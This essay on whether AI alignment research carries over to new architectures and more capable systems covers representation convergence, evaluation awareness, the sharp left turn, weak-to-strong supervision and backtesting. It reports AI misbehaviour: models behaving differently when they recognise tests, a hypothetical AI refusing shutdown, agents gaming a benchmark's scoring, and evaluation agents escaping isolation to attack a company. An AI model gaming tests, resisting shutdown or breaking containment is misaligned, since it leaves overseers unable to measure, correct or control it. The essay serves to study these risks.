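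They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model represented as most similar. They made the same kind of list for its caption with the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those of the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, while chance would give about 0.01 in a set of 1,024 pairs. The agreement is therefore real, but on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same.

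Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training favours simple solutions. None of these reasons involves attention, so they should hold for other architectures that learn from broad data. They would not apply to a special-purpose system, such as one that only predicts protein shapes, and Huh and colleagues accept that such systems might not converge.

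In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks describe each picture with more numbers, which makes accidental resemblance more likely. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so more pairs give more chances of a high score.

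To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the similarity many times. They took a score that only 5% of shuffled data would exceed as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

If the observed similarity is 0.60, the threshold 0.50 and the maximum 1, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A negative score counts as zero. They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

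*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the emphasis on neighbours. It reports that large-scale structure converges too, as long as the comparison covers only how the data points are related. Agreement becomes much weaker as the comparison depends more on exact distances. The paper examined only one kind of large-scale structure, a skeleton that connects all the data points. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

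In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the text embeddings of two models without ever showing it the same text in both. Text embeddings are the lists of numbers that search software uses to compare documents. The translator learned to produce output that looked like the second model's embeddings, and to recover the originals when translating back. In the best cases, the translated embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct one. This would be difficult if the models agreed only about each text's immediate neighbours, so text models may have more in common with each other than with vision models. But the text models in this experiment were transformers, so it tested translation across differences in size, layout and training data, not across different kinds of network.

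### Whether the data explain the agreement

Nearly all of these networks learned by gradient descent from similar data. The Pythia and Mamba models in *Towards Universality* even learned from the same text, split into the same word fragments. The agreement between networks may therefore depend on the data or on gradient descent, so we learn little from it about networks trained on other data or by another method.

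Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that the structure of language matters more than architecture, but they didn't vary the language. Researchers could do so by training a transformer and a Mamba model on each of two very different datasets. If models with the same data resembled each other more than models with the same design, the data would be the main cause. Training a network of the same design without gradient descent would test the remaining explanation, that gradient descent produces the result. The transformer with weights set by hand is a small example of such a test, and the linear layout didn't appear in it.

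Comparisons between pictures and captions help somewhat, because the two kinds of data look nothing alike. But people took the pictures and wrote the captions, so both reflect what people find worth recording. Huh and colleagues also point to similarities between artificial networks and brains, which no developer trained. That would be the widest change of architecture anyone has tested, though Gröger and colleagues cite work in which the networks that seemed most like the brain changed with the choice of similarity measure.

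Existing architectures are also an unrepresentative sample. Developers prefer designs that run fast on available chips, and Huh and colleagues note that many developers deliberately imitate human reasoning. An AI that designed its successor might do neither. A concept would carry over to that successor only if a condition like the one for natural latents held, and we can't establish that from agreement among today's networks.

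### Findings that transfer and methods that can be rerun

Suppose the first AI able to take control from people isn't an LLM. Suppose also that it is at least as capable as today's LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things. Research on LLMs could still help, either because its findings also hold for the new system or because researchers can apply the same methods to that system and produce new findings.

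Methods carry over more easily. Many safety tests measure only what a system does, for example whether it can break into a computer network or whether it behaves worse when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. The same software can run these tests on almost any system that accepts the tasks. Researchers have also trained LLMs to pursue a hidden objective and asked other teams to discover it, and they could repeat this with any system they can train. They could also train a new system in one narrow bad habit and see whether it starts to misbehave more broadly, as LLMs do in emergent misalignment.

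Some interpretability methods may carry over too. Sparse autoencoders rely on the fact that a system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task, which should be true of other general systems. Research on chains of thought is the clearest exception, since it can't be applied to a system that doesn't write out its reasoning.

Findings about LLMs may not hold for a different architecture, because another system may generalise differently from the same training. A questionnaire that identifies flattering LLMs might be useless for predicting how another kind of AI treats its users. A system that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave may also differ from one that came to misbehave by accident, and the difference could be larger than it is for LLMs. If different architectures converge on similar representations, researchers might be able to translate the new system's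 internal activity into an LLM's concepts and then into English. The evidence for convergence is not yet good enough to count on this.

Even when a method can be rerun on a new system, researchers get no warning of problems until they rerun it. They would need access to the system and enough time to test it before it could do serious harm. AI coding assistants might shorten the work from months to days, but they can't give researchers access to the system.

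LLM research may also matter even if its results don't transfer to a new architecture, because LLMs will probably help to build, train and supervise whatever replaces them. LLMs with hidden goals could sabotage that work or steer the new system towards those goals. Developers could use trustworthy LLMs as monitors. The LLMs would also have to make a real effort on problems where people can't easily check the answer, and not claim too early that a successor is safe. However, more reliable LLMs would also speed up the development of their successors.

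### Assuming that future systems are neural networks

In *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, the forum writer NickGabs describes a tradeoff in how much to assume about future systems. The more researchers assume, the more they can prove or measure, but the greater the risk that an assumption is false. NickGabs thinks that agent foundations assumes too little to make progress, and that "future systems will be like the LLMs of 2023" may assume too much. The compromise is to assume that future systems will be neural networks.

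NickGabs considers the assumption that advanced AI will be a neural network safer than the alternatives. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility, but it could be a neural network either way. The assumption is especially plausible if dangerous AI arrives soon, which is also when current research matters most.

It also helps researchers study why a network may acquire a goal that its developers didn't intend. This problem comes from training, so a general theory of agents does little to explain it. A science of deep learning could investigate which goals gradient descent tends to produce. For example, under one hypothesis, networks learn many separate skills, starting with the most useful. If so, a small set of skills that made a network generally intelligent would appear early in training, not unexpectedly near the end. NickGabs admits that researchers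 still dispute findings like these, but thinks that further experiments could settle them.

A reader's comment on the post argues that human values have to survive two steps. The first is the arrival of a transformer that is smarter than any person. The second is when that transformer writes a successor, which may be a hand-coded search program or a network with a different learning rule. The commenter argues that stopping progress before the second step would be as hard as stopping it now.

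This is a serious objection to relying on the science of deep learning alone, but a weaker objection to starting with it. An aligned transformer could study its successor before building it, and would do this better than people can. This works only if the transformer is aligned and its developers give it time to do that study, so the assumption about neural networks postpones the general problem without solving it.

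### A conjecture for every architecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to avoid the choice by stating a conjecture about architectures in general. It hopes to calculate from a model's weights how often the model will do something catastrophic, without waiting for examples, because testing can miss rare behavior. If the chance is one in a million per conversation, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing.

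For example, suppose an artificial neuron's input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One could estimate the average output by sampling random inputs, which takes about 3,400 draws for a typical error of 0.01. One could also calculate it from the formula for the bell curve, which gives 0.399 without any sampling. ARC calls the second kind of method *mechanistic*. ARC has no exact definition of the word, but the main idea is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

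According to ARC's *matching sampling principle*, for any architecture and any desired precision, some mechanistic method estimates a model's average behaviour at least as well as sampling does. The claim concerns averages over models with random weights, so the method may do badly on a few of them. ARC has such a method for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of many-layered network. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs and uses it to calculate a description of each layer's activity in turn. It needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy.

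Under the principle, every architecture has a suitable method, but the method may differ from one architecture to another. The conjecture could therefore remain true after a move from perceptrons to transformers even if the known method no longer worked. One ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, writes that ARC still learns important lessons each time it works out a method for a new architecture. He would like academics to extend the work to transformers and even beyond neural networks to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

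Trained models raise a further difficulty because their weights are far from random. ARC plans to watch training, detect structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as advice. The same researcher calls many of these ideas half-baked and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Cryptographers also believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting the finished network wouldn't help, which is one reason ARC wants to watch training. Its plan would then need access to the training process, whatever the architecture.

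## Testing a result against a large increase in capability

Researchers can check whether a finding depends on the transformer by repeating the experiment on another architecture, such as Mamba. They can't do the same for a large increase in capability, because the systems that worry them most are more capable than any that exist. A more capable model may also realise that it is in an experiment.

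### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell the two situations apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one random transcript of each kind, it would assign the higher probability to the test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

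A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 8%. If an otherwise identical successor recognises 90% of them, they will measure 1%. The successor will seem eight times safer, even though it behaves the same way with users.

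### Strategies that work only on weaker systems

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a method could pass every test on weak systems and then fail on strong ones. In *Magical Categories* he discussed a plan published in 2001 by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Developers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would be far too good at recognising human expressions to make that mistake.

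In *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* (30 August 2008), Yudkowsky tried to explain why such plans seem reasonable. People often reason about which way a quantity will move without calculating how far, as when they turn up the heat to make water boil sooner. Happy people smile more, so it seems that an AI that seeks smiles will make people happier. This is roughly true of a weak AI, which can get smiles only by being helpful or amusing. A much stronger one could drug people, rewire their brains or manufacture objects that count as smiles. Its reward is the same, but it can now earn it without making anyone happy.

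If that is right, the failure appears only once the AI has those extra options, when it may be too capable for anyone to correct. Yudkowsky was therefore dismissive of developers who promised to test for such problems and fix any they found.

One reader thought the argument relied on the assumption that a single AI would suddenly overtake everything else. The reader expected many AI systems of different abilities, which would have reasons to stop any one of them from getting far ahead. The reader also thought that people with an AI slightly below human level would be better equipped to solve the problem than people working alone. Another reader asked what a system below human level could do to one above it.

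The smiles example is still relevant to RLHF, where a model's score comes from a network that predicts what raters will prefer. A weak model can raise its score mostly by giving better answers, but a stronger one may also find answers that only look better to the raters. The argument shows only that tests on weak systems can't rule out this kind of failure. Whether a particular method will fail depends on whether extra capability gives the model a new way to get reward.

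### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of the argument is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, into fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. He thinks the AI's alignment will at the same moment be "revealed to be shallow", because it won't extend as far as the abilities do. He has in mind the sort of general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees don't, which wouldn't require the AI to redesign itself.

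His main evidence is human evolution. Apes with hunger and sexual desire left more descendants, so natural selection favoured those desires. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand natural selection, they didn't adopt maximizing descendants as their own goal, and they invented condoms. Abilities that evolved on the savanna got humans to the Moon, but human desires became less closely tied to reproduction.

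Soares also gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Accurate reasoning helps with almost every task, so many different kinds of training push a system towards the same ways of thinking. No comparable force pushes it towards the goals its developers prefer, because training corrects false beliefs that lead to bad predictions but doesn't correct a wrong goal that earns the right score. Once an AI can plan well, it also has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, which works against any habit of accepting shutdown that its developers have instilled.

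He imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer questions about moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It still judges probabilities accurately, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

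Soares asks whether his view is unfalsifiable. He expects AI systems to keep improving on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, so he doesn't count such improvement against his view. He admits this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could watching AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance which thresholds. By the standard Ngo applied to expected utility theory, this is a serious weakness. Soares could reduce it by naming a few abilities and the failures he expects to accompany them.

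Soares treats good scientific reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals as parts of one structure. A reader of the post questioned the order in which these abilities would arrive. The reader compared Soares to someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are equivalent. That person might have predicted that people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon be able to create vast amounts of matter. The prediction would have been wrong, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Similarly, AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursues goals coherently enough to resist its developers. Researchers would then have superhuman help with alignment before they faced the worst dangers.

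### Whether current AI is the wrong thing to study

Thane Ruthenis goes further than Soares in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Ruthenis points out that the classic arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that model the world and secretly plan, as people do, while experiments on LLMs concern whatever current training methods produce. It would take strong evidence to show that these are the same kind of system, even though people call both "AI". He compares using LLMs to study AGI with studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a debate in moral philosophy.

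Ruthenis accepted the evidence that LLMs were fairly safe. He thought developers could make them a thousand times larger, with the same training setup, without producing a system that plots against people. But he believed that LLMs were safe because they couldn't plan in this way, and that they would never make great scientific discoveries for the same reason. Developers want such discoveries, so they will look for changes that remove this limit. He feared that somebody would make a small improvement to the design, still think of the result as an LLM, and not notice that the old evidence of safety no longer applied.

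A commenter replied that AI no smarter than people could still transform alignment research by working much faster and more cheaply. The commenter also saw about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while remaining unable to plan anything complicated without writing its reasoning down, which would let supervisors read its plans. Another reader thought the chance was far higher. The first commenter added that researchers can learn more about future systems by building a dangerous property into a current model and studying it than by watching how ordinary chatbots behave. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate, but stood by the narrower claim that the limits of an LLM's internal reasoning may not be the limits of an AGI's.

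The narrower claim is hard to dispute, but events have weakened the broader one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. These agents came from the same line of development as the chatbots of 2023, so it now seems less likely that dangerous AI will be an entirely different kind of system. Ruthenis could answer that the training setup had changed since 2023, because developers had added much more reinforcement learning.

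### What counts as an advance

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human history does not support Soares. The animals of one generation may together take billions of learning steps, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and natural selection changes the next generation only slightly. Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to humans teaching their children, which let knowledge accumulate instead of being lost. AI training has never had this problem, because developers spend most of their computing power on one large model, which keeps what it learns. He concludes that AI will not make a similar jump.

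Pope also argues that alignment techniques such as RLHF have already kept working through many improvements to AI training. For example, developers can replace Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, with a newer one called Lion. He expects this to have very little effect on how nice the resulting model is, apart from any effect on how well the training works. More generally, he expects alignment to depend much more on the training data than on such choices.

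Commenters objected that by an advance, Soares and Yudkowsky mean that a model becomes able to do something new, such as translate between English and French. A change of training algorithm may not give it any new ability. One commenter agreed that the abilities that had appeared by then hadn't conflicted with alignment techniques, but said that the sharp left turn is supposed to involve many abilities arriving at nearly the same time, unlike any earlier advance. Another participant answered that Pope's examples were about a different danger, in which AI systems take over AI research and make the same kinds of improvement that people make now.

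RLHF still works after a change of training algorithm, but that change is too minor to show much about whether RLHF will work after a large increase in capability. It would be better evidence if RLHF still worked after a model gained a new ability, though the result may depend on the ability. One commenter asked whether techniques that stop a chatbot from offending its users would also stop an AI biologist from accidentally killing patients. Someone on Pope's side answered that more capable systems had generally been easier to work with. Both can be right, because a model that understands its instructions better will follow them better, even if its developers left something out of them.

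*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, finds Pope's account of human history incomplete. It divides progress into three parts: generating and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. Pope discusses mainly the sharing. The review gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data, because they can judge for themselves which ideas make sense. An AI that could do this in every field might move far beyond its training. According to the review, which appeared shortly after OpenAI's o1, publicly available models couldn't yet do this to any significant degree.

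The review suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people keep checking and correcting an AI's work, they also keep correcting its goals, and alignment may keep up with capability. If the AI learns by itself, it discovers options that nobody trained it to handle, as humans did with contraception. Evidence about physics and biology will still correct its mistaken beliefs, but not its goals. The review is mostly pessimistic, but it points out that researchers can track how much each new model learns without correction from people.

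### Repeating a result across model sizes

Researchers can't test the systems they care about, so one substitute is to repeat an experiment on models of increasing size and extend the trend. The studies of emergent misalignment did part of this by reproducing the effect in models with half a billion weights.

A trend can look regular just before it ends. Suppose researchers train five models to be honest and measure how often each still lies. They also want to know how often three larger models, which they haven't tested, would lie. The rates below are invented.

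| Weights | Measured rate of lying | Steady trend | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 billion | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 16 billion | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 64 billion | not tested | 6% | 6.2% |
| 256 billion | not tested | 4% | 44% |
| 1,024 billion | not tested | 2% | 82% |

If *d* is the number of times the size has doubled since the smallest model, the steady trend is

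rate = 12 − *d*

and the threshold curve is

rate = 12 − *d* + 80 / (1 + e^(−3(*d* − 8)))

The extra term adds 40 percentage points after eight doublings, at 256 billion weights, but less than a thousandth of a point at 16 billion. Researchers could not tell the two curves apart by testing the five smaller models, even if they repeated the experiment as many times as was realistic. Adding a model with 64 billion weights would hardly help, because the difference there is only 0.2 points.

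Such a threshold could easily have an ordinary cause. During training, people or software catch a weak model's lies and penalise them, so the model lies less. A bigger model is better at understanding what its supervisors want, so it lies less still. But at some size a model might start to tell lies that its supervisors believe, and from then on the same training rewards lying. Researchers who knew this could measure how often supervisors miss a lie instead of the overall rate of lying. That number might rise gradually well before the rate of lying does. Testing a series of model sizes is therefore much more useful if researchers have an idea of what would end the trend.

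Size is also only one source of capability. Much of the recent progress has come from more reinforcement learning and from letting models use tools and work for longer. Comparing models that differ only in size doesn't test the effect of these changes, so a finding that holds at every size may still fail after a month of additional training.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

A second substitute recreates the relationship between people and superhuman AI at a lower level of capability. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The weak model, which stands in for human supervisors, labels examples, often wrongly, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. They call it *weak-to-strong generalisation* when the strong model outperforms its supervisor.

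This can happen because the strong student model already knows a good deal from pretraining. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern, the rule behind the correct labels is the easiest thing for the student to learn, but the student may learn a mistake that the supervisor makes repeatedly.

Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

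The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 75. Then the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a model with half a billion weights, and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

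Some of their methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another, which scored 0.75, kept only the examples whose labels fitted the student's internal representation, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Methods like the second use the student's existing representations to filter out the supervisor's mistakes.

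The figure of 0.97 calls for some caution because the agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions and see the score each time, which gave them many chances to find a method that suited this particular test. Some agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with supervision. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Wen and colleagues detected and disqualified such entries.

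Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code. So whether the second method carried over depended more on the student's prior knowledge than on the strength of the method.

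Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so a better one might have done more. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge well enough, because they only asked it to choose between A and B, without reasoning. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. Even with a PGR near 1, such a method is shallow, because it may not work on a different model.

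Weak-to-strong experiments differ from the real problem in at least three ways. A small model's mistakes may be nothing like people's. The student has no reason to mislead its supervisor, whereas a superhuman AI might, and the methods that worked best relied on the student's knowledge. Researchers also need the correct answers to calculate a PGR, and nobody will have them for the questions on which people most need help from superhuman AI.

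### Ten failures and larger models

A study from August 2026 combines automated research with a series of tests on unfamiliar material and larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and the pursuit of power. For each one, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. An agent would write down a method, train the model for about half an hour, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was

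share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untreated model's score and 1 is perfect. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.4 of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 0.1 on the other, the geometric mean is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. If it closes nothing on one of them, the mean is 0, however well it does on the other. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving behaviour on a single benchmark.

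Chen and colleagues then used tests that the agents had never seen, and the agents' top method beat the untreated model for all ten failures. Some of these tests were harder than others. The test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data moved from ordinary text to an AI agent that uses tools, while the test for the pursuit of power used more games from a benchmark that the agents had already trained against. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which suggests that variety in the benchmarks made the methods more robust.

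The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced misbehaviour in almost all of a further set of audits, in which another AI invented new scenarios and tried to provoke the model over several turns. But the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The researchers had a rule against methods that damage general abilities, but they used too few questions to reliably detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

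A factor of 4.7 is a little over two doublings. In the invented honesty-training example, a model 4.7 times as large as the biggest one tested would have about 75 billion weights, and the threshold would add less than half a point to its rate of lying. The study's tests on larger models are valuable, but they cover only a small increase in size.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues came closer to the situation developers will face. They had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had received little of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on the audits to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

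The researchers rejected any solution that made the model better at recognising tests, since that could have raised its score without improving its behaviour. But the difference in capability between the two models was small. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on Epoch AI's index, and the early Opus scored 158. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that frontier models improve by about 14 points a year, so two points amount to roughly seven weeks of progress.

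Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That would have been the most relevant test for a sharp left turn, because such training is one of the main ways developers raise capability. A threshold would hide failures that are too minor in today's models for anyone to have studied, and Chen and colleagues point out that such failures therefore have no benchmark.

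### Testing old techniques on newer models

A third substitute is *backtesting*. Investors backtest a trading strategy by trying it on past prices. Similarly, an alignment researcher would develop a technique using only an old model, then test whether it prevents a failure in a newer model that already exists.

A participant in an online discussion proposed this test in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Could researchers who were able to experiment only on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, have found a technique that would have prevented the attack when applied to the much more capable model OpenAI was testing in 2026? The participant would be very encouraged if a few years of work on GPT-4o were enough, but otherwise would have almost no hope that people could align a superintelligence on the first attempt.

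Another participant answered that the experiment could settle the question only if old techniques failed on a newer model. Success would show that they carried over this time, but the important case is a future model that may differ from all earlier ones in just the way that matters. Developers are also most likely to take an irreversible step when they can't see how their experience fails to apply.

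This logic is right, but success should count for more. A technique that had worked across several large increases in capability would deserve more trust than one that had worked across none, especially if its inventors had explained why it should and predicted where it would stop working. Its record would still provide little evidence about whether it could handle an ability that first appeared in the next model.

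Nobody appears to have run such a backtest. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 comes closest, but both models are from the same period, and Sonnet 5 could test its solutions on the stronger model and revise them. In a backtest, researchers would have to finish the technique before they saw the newer model.

Hindsight would be the hardest thing to control. AI safety researchers all know about the attack on Hugging Face now, and would be tempted to design a technique specifically against it. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. A researcher who knows this could train GPT-4o not to interfere with scoring and claim to have foreseen the problem. One remedy is for a separate group to choose the failure and keep it secret until the technique is final. Another is to give the research to AI agents whose training data ends before the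 attack.

For a proper comparison, the researchers should also train two copies of the newer model from the same starting point, one with the old technique and one without, and place both in a sealed copy of the situation in which the failure occurred. Suppose the technique had reduced cheating in GPT-4o from 20% of runs to 2%, a reduction of nine tenths. If the newer model cheats in 30% of runs without the technique and 3% with it, the technique works as well as it did before. If the newer model still cheats in 24% of runs with the technique, the reduction is only one fifth, and the technique has lost most of its effect.

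Researchers need many runs to test whether a technique prevents a rare failure. If the untreated model attacks another company in 5% of runs, a useless technique still has a 5% chance of producing no attacks in about 59 runs. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, the researchers would need about 3,000 runs for the same 5% chance. They would also have to check whether the newer model recognises the situation, since its training data may include news reports about the attack.

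One success could be luck, especially if twenty teams each submitted a technique and only one worked. The organisers should therefore report every attempt and repeat the trial with several pairs of models and several kinds of failure. Some failures should be ones the old model already showed in a mild form, and others should require abilities it lacked. For example, GPT-4o could cheat on a programming test, but it couldn't have coordinated hundreds of agents in an attack. If techniques carried over for the first kind of failure but not the second, researchers would have direct evidence of where experience with weaker systems stops being useful.

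Only a few companies could run this trial, because it requires an unfinished version of a leading model and enough computing power to train it twice. They already have most of what they need, including the older models, the environments where the failures occurred, and records of those failures.

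## Whether alignment needs deep theory and who could recognise it

A backtest could show that alignment techniques have carried over to stronger models so far. Some researchers think no such record would be enough, because sooner or later an AI will have a real chance to take power, and nobody can test that situation in advance. They believe people need a deep theory of how AI systems think before anyone builds a system that strong.

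### The argument for deep theory

Soares makes this case in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), and he and Yudkowsky make it again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. One can set it out in four steps:

1. The causes of an AI's behaviour will be different in the first very dangerous systems from what they are in systems people can study now.
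2. If alignment fails in one of those systems, people may get no chance to correct the mistake.
3. Nobody can rely on a shallow result once the causes behind it have changed.
4. Alignment therefore needs a theory that is deep with respect to that change.

Soares supports the claim about causes with an analogy. Suppose a country considering Bob for dictator first tries him out as pretend dictator of his town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could beat him up or refuse him the job, and he has no army. An AI that could overpower everyone would likewise have an option it never had in training. Developers could fake that option in a simulation, but they would need a theory of the AI's thinking to know whether the simulation produced the same state of mind as the real opportunity would.

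Even an excellent theory can fail in a new setting. Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, but not to send a probe across space at nearly the speed of light, and the only warnings of its limits were small anomalies such as Mercury's orbit. Soares therefore thinks people should ask as little as possible of the first powerful AI.

Satellite navigation shows why it matters whether people can correct an error. Because of relativity, satellite clocks gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels 11 kilometres in that time, so a system designed with Newton's physics alone would drift by about that much each day. But engineers would notice the drift and adjust the clocks. Soares is worried about errors that leave nobody able to correct them.

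Two of the three obstacles Soares names are the need to succeed on the first critical attempt and the tendency of alignment research to make AI more capable. He expects that a close look at how a network works would reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling it might let people direct the AI, but it would also make the AI faster and more reliable, and he expects those improvements to come first. One reader replied that directing an AI and improving it require different kinds of understanding, since predicting a network's large-scale behaviour may not take the fine detail needed to rebuild it efficiently.

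The remaining obstacle Soares names is that officials won't be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Given all three obstacles, he would rather stop than fund theorists and carry on, and he would seek a good future by some other route, such as copying human minds into computers. Making AI a science again is his second choice. His argument is about what safety would require, so someone can accept it and still doubt that anybody will produce the theory in time.

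### If the change is gradual

The argument is strongest if the change comes suddenly. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a critic of the book says its case may be plausible without a radical break, but certain only with one. Clara Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book doesn't fully explain its premises. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers parables and vague theory in place of evidence. They work for Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint about evidence is similar to Ngo's.

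If the change is gradual, developers can retest every method on each new system, which partly makes up for the lack of a deep theory. For example, an economist who checked the old Phillips curve every year would have seen it fail in the second year of the new policy.

Retesting works only if the tests are accurate and people can fix the problems they find. A model that recognises tests may make the results unreliable. Even if capability rises smoothly, an AI's options can change abruptly, because an AI that is almost able to overpower everyone has little reason to try until it can. But Bob's country could test him by making him a real mayor, with a real budget he could steal from, instead of a pretend dictator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took a real opportunity far short of taking over the world, and people found out. At least some failures will therefore come early enough to study.

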